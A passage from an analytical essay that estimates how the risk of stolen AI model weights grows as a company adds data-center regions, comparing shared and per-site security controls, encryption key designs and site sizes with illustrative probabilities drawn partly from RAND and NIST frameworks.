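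The company's most important decision is therefore whether to accept a partner at all, which it makes before it chooses cities. Once it has accepted one, further regions with that partner are about as risky as any others. Stopping at one or two gains the company little, because it has already taken on most of the risk for a small part of the business.

Connections between sites are easy to overlook. According to Mondaq, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) warns that when several data centers train a model together over public networks, attackers can intercept the traffic between them. Sites that only serve a model exchange far less data, but each needs every new version. If all sites can copy from one another, K sites have K(K − 1)/2 connections, so going from 3 sites to 12 raises the number from 3 to 66. If they all copy from one central store, it rises only from 3 to 12. Encryption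 protects the traffic in both cases, so a thief would look for a badly configured machine at one end of a connection, and the central store leaves fewer ends to check.

### Security controls that a company pays for once

Protections can be sorted in the same way as risks. RAND's 2026 framework for Security Level 3 (SL3) has 262 controls, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. They address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible for organized criminals and insiders. CNSS (2022), the American committee that sets rules for national security systems, lists the catalog's families of controls, which can be roughly sorted by name. A company needs planning and program management only once, but it needs physical protection, maintenance and media protection (the handling of disks and other storage) at every building.

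Identification and authentication belong with the controls bought once, as long as all sites share a login system. Personnel security belongs there only in part, because the company writes its screening rules once but has to apply them to each new technician.

The measures that RAND (2024) listed for SL3 allow a finer sorting:

| How the company pays | Examples from RAND's list | What they mainly lower |
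|---|---|---|
| Once | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; approval by several people; an inventory of all software; an insider threat program | Hazard of the shared layer |
| Once for the design, then some work at each site | Comparing machines with an approved configuration; very frequent software updates; automated detection of unusual activity | Hazard of the shared layer and of the sites |
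| Again at every site | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and for planted devices; devices used only for the weights; test break-ins | Hazard of the sites and nodes |

RAND listed 40 measures at this level beyond those carried over from lower levels, and only the five in the bottom row are mainly work inside each building. A company that has reached SL3 at three sites therefore already has most of the measures in place for a fourth, provided the new site uses the same systems. The five in the bottom row are mostly labor, which a company has to keep paying for.

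Controls in the middle row gain the most value from an expansion. In the fleet above, better disk encryption costs $5 million to design and removes 0.09 points of hazard at every site, so it removes 0.27 points at 3 sites and 1.08 at 12, for little more money. Halving the shared hazard would be worth almost four times as much as better encryption with 3 sites, but about the same with 12. A small company can therefore have good reason to reject such a control as too expensive and then buy it after expanding.

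The comparison between a control in the top row and one in the bottom row doesn't depend on the number of sites in this way. If guards cost $1 million a year per site and remove 0.1 points at each, each full point costs $10 million a year, whether the company has 3 sites or 12. A shared control that removes one point for less than that is a better buy at either size. More sites do raise the total cost of guards, though, and a company on a fixed budget will be tempted to spread the same guards more thinly.

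Some of the shared controls that are easiest to set up protect only the systems they are applied to. In a separate list of controls for organizations that deploy AI, RAND starts the section on model weights with encryption and role-based access limits. A central team can set both rules in an afternoon, but they don't apply to a new region whose storage is outside the central system. That region has to be counted as a new key store and a new set of administrators. NIST's catalog also has a control for managing chosen protections centrally, listed as PL-9 in the copy on cyber.trackr.live. An auditor could start with that control by asking which of the new region's protections the company manages centrally.

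When a developer rents its machines, the data center operator does most of the work in the bottom row. Mondaq reports that under NIST's draft, the operator, the tenants and the model owners share responsibility for securing data centers with several tenants, with more weight on the operator's part. The developer can't hire the guards itself, but it can write the sweeps and test break-ins into the contract and ask to send its own testers.

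SL3 isn't meant to stop governments, so a site in a country that may compel its staff would keep most of its 3% hazard even if the company put all 262 controls in place there. Stronger measures take longer than the six to twelve months RAND allows for SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in discussing the most sophisticated attackers, says securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. A company that opens nine sites in one year can't count on having those protections when the sites open.

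Better hardware could eventually move work from the bottom row to the middle one. In 2024, RAND recommended that the industry develop devices similar to hardware security modules, the sealed boxes banks use to store cryptographic keys, with an interface designed for AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes such hardware and expects it to shrink the attack surface dramatically. Guards would then matter less, because a stolen box would be hard to open. But every site would depend on the same design, so a flaw in it would be a flaw in the shared layer.

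### Fewer and larger sites

If the company puts its 12,000 nodes into 3 sites of 4,000 instead of 12 sites of 1,000, the hazard is 2% + 0.6% + 1.2%, or 3.8%. The nodes still add 1.2 points, but the company avoids the 1.8 points that nine more sites would add. To get down to 3.8% with 12 sites, it would have to cut the hazard of each site from 0.2% to 0.05%.

This calculation assumes that a larger site needs no more trusted people than a small one. That is about right for guards, since one gate needs the same shifts whether it protects 1,000 machines or 4,000. It is wrong for technicians if their number grows with the number of machines that break. If the staff's share of the hazard quadruples along with the size of the site, the total is 4.7%, and the company keeps only half of the benefit.

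*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, such as the data center that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors can check whether governments are following agreed limits on how AI is used. Inspectors would have to be able to see every running copy, which is only practical when there are few places to watch. The paper adds that the weights would need very strong security, which another party must be able to verify. A company that spreads its weights over many regions now could therefore find it harder to take part in such an agreement later.

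Companies still have reasons to serve from abroad, mainly data rules that keep some customers' records inside their country. With fewer sites, a fire or power failure at one also takes down a larger share of the service. But for a company whose customers can tolerate a tenth of a second of delay and whose data is allowed to leave the country, the larger site is the better default.

### Smaller models in riskier countries

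A company that has to operate in a risky country can still choose which models it keeps there. If the twelfth site, which has a hazard of 3%, serves only a smaller model, the leading model's hazard falls from 8.4% to 5.3%, the total for the other eleven sites and the shared layer. The smaller model's hazard is still 8.4% if the company also serves it everywhere else. If the leading model is worth $2 billion and the smaller one $200 million, both invented figures, the 3.1% at the risky site amounts to an expected loss of $62 million a year for the leading model and $6.2 million for the smaller one.

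The right model size depends on what thieves could get elsewhere. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. At its riskiest sites, a company could therefore serve a model whose weights are already public, and those sites would add no risk of weight theft whatever the local police did. Customers there would get a service several months behind the best, and some would presumably go to a less careful competitor.

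As with stolen attestation keys, the benefit depends on a key service that never releases the leading model's key to the risky site.

### Separate keys for each region

Regions that store the same weights can encrypt their copies with one shared key or with a separate key for each region. A thief who gets both the file and the key at one region succeeds either way. The choice makes a large difference when thieves can combine what they take from different regions, because a shared key stolen at one region decrypts a file stolen at another.

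Let f be the yearly chance that a thief copies the encrypted file from a particular region and k the chance that a thief obtains the key that the region holds, and assume that all these events are independent. With one common key, a file from any region and a key from any region are enough:

P = [1 − (1 − f)^K] × [1 − (1 − k)^K] ≈ K²fk

With separate keys, the file and the key have to come from the same region:

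P = 1 − (1 − fk)^K ≈ Kfk

With an invented f of 5% and k of 2%, the result is as follows.

| Regions | One common key, kept in every region | A separate key in each region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 9.9% | 1.2% |

Going from 3 regions to 12 makes theft about twelve times as likely if every region keeps a common key, and four times as likely if each has a separate one. The common key is thus the only arrangement in which risk grows much faster than the number of regions. Inspecting the regions one at a time would not reveal this, because each would look the same as before.

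The company could instead keep all keys in one central service. The thief would then need a file from any region and one break-in at the service. If the service is as hard to break into as a single region's key store, the risk for 12 regions is 0.9%. It should be harder, since the company has only one to guard. Separate keys for each region still help, because a thief who impersonates a machine in one region gets a key that opens only that region's file, and the company can withdraw that key without stopping the other regions. However, every region would depend on the central service to restart its machines. None of these designs stops a thief who can read the decrypted weights from a working chip.

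### Avoiding a new software stack

The second stack adds 0.6 points, the same as two ordinary sites with their nodes. If a cloud provider offers capacity on its own chips in a region where nothing else is available, a sales team would count one new region, but the layered sum would rise by as much as it would for three. A company that accepts such an offer should at least run the new stack at as many sites as is convenient, because the hazard the stack adds doesn't depend on how many sites use it.

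A new stack can also be safer than new sites. Suppose the company needs 3,000 more nodes and can either install new chips in its existing buildings or put familiar chips at three new sites. The nodes add 0.3 points of risk either way. The new stack adds another 0.6, as do the three new sites together, so the two options are equally risky. If the familiar chips would need more than three new sites, the new chips are safer. The break-even number of sites is the hazard of the stack divided by the hazard of a site, so a company with well-guarded buildings should be more reluctant to take on new software than one with poorly guarded buildings.

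### Ten times higher, ten times lower

None of the hazards in the fleet is based on a measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, apparently not counting leaks by people who had received a copy legitimately. Any of the three inputs could well be off by a factor of ten, so the table recomputes the layered sum with one input changed at a time.

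| Input changed | Hazard at 3 sites | Hazard at 12 sites | Points added | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 5.6% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Shared layer × 10 (20%) | 20.9% | 23.6% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Shared layer ÷ 10 (0.2%) | 1.1% | 3.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Each site × 10 (2%) | 8.3% | 27.2% | 18.9 | 3.3 |
| Each site ÷ 10 (0.02%) | 2.4% | 3.4% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Each node × 10 (0.001%) | 5.6% | 16.4% | 10.8 | 2.9 |
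| Each node ÷ 10 (0.00001%) | 2.6% | 4.5% | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The multiple ranges from 1.1 to 3.5, which covers most of the gap between the purely shared model and independent copies. The points added don't depend on the shared layer, so a company that doesn't know how safe its login system is can still estimate how much risk nine more sites would add, if it knows something about its buildings and machines. If the company has misjudged how many thieves want its weights, all three hazards are wrong by the same factor and the multiple stays at 1.9.

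Changing one input at a time makes the middle of the range look more likely than it is. If each of the three hazards could be ten times lower than its estimate, equal to it or ten times higher, there are 27 combinations. The expansion raises the total hazard by less than half in 8 of them and multiplies it by 2.8 or more in 13. Only 6 fall in between, including the central estimate of 1.9, because one term usually dominates when the inputs vary this widely. Someone who reports "about double" as the likely result is averaging a small increase with a much larger one.

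The absence of known thefts narrows this only a little. In the earlier example of 15 company-years without a theft, if every company had 3 sites, the chance of such a record would be 65% at the fleet's annual risk of 2.9%. It would be 85% if the shared hazard were ten times lower and 29% if the site hazards were ten times higher, so the record is consistent with both. Only the case with a shared hazard of 20% looks doubtful, at 4%, and even then undetected thefts could explain the record.

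In deciding whether to expand, the increase in percentage points is more useful than the factor by which the risk grows, because the company can convert it into an expected loss in dollars. The expansion raises the yearly probability of theft by 2.6 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the expected loss rises by $52 million a year, or a little under $6 million for each new region, and a region that earns more than this covers its added risk. If site hazards are ten times higher, the expected loss rises by $317 million a year, or $35 million per region, and a small region might no longer be worth opening. Estimating the site hazard to within a factor of three would settle many such cases, and the company can improve its estimate with test break-ins at its existing sites.

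The $2 billion covers only the company's own loss. *AI Security Priorities* points out that a country could also lose years of technological advantage from a theft. A government that included that loss would put a much higher price on each region than the company does.
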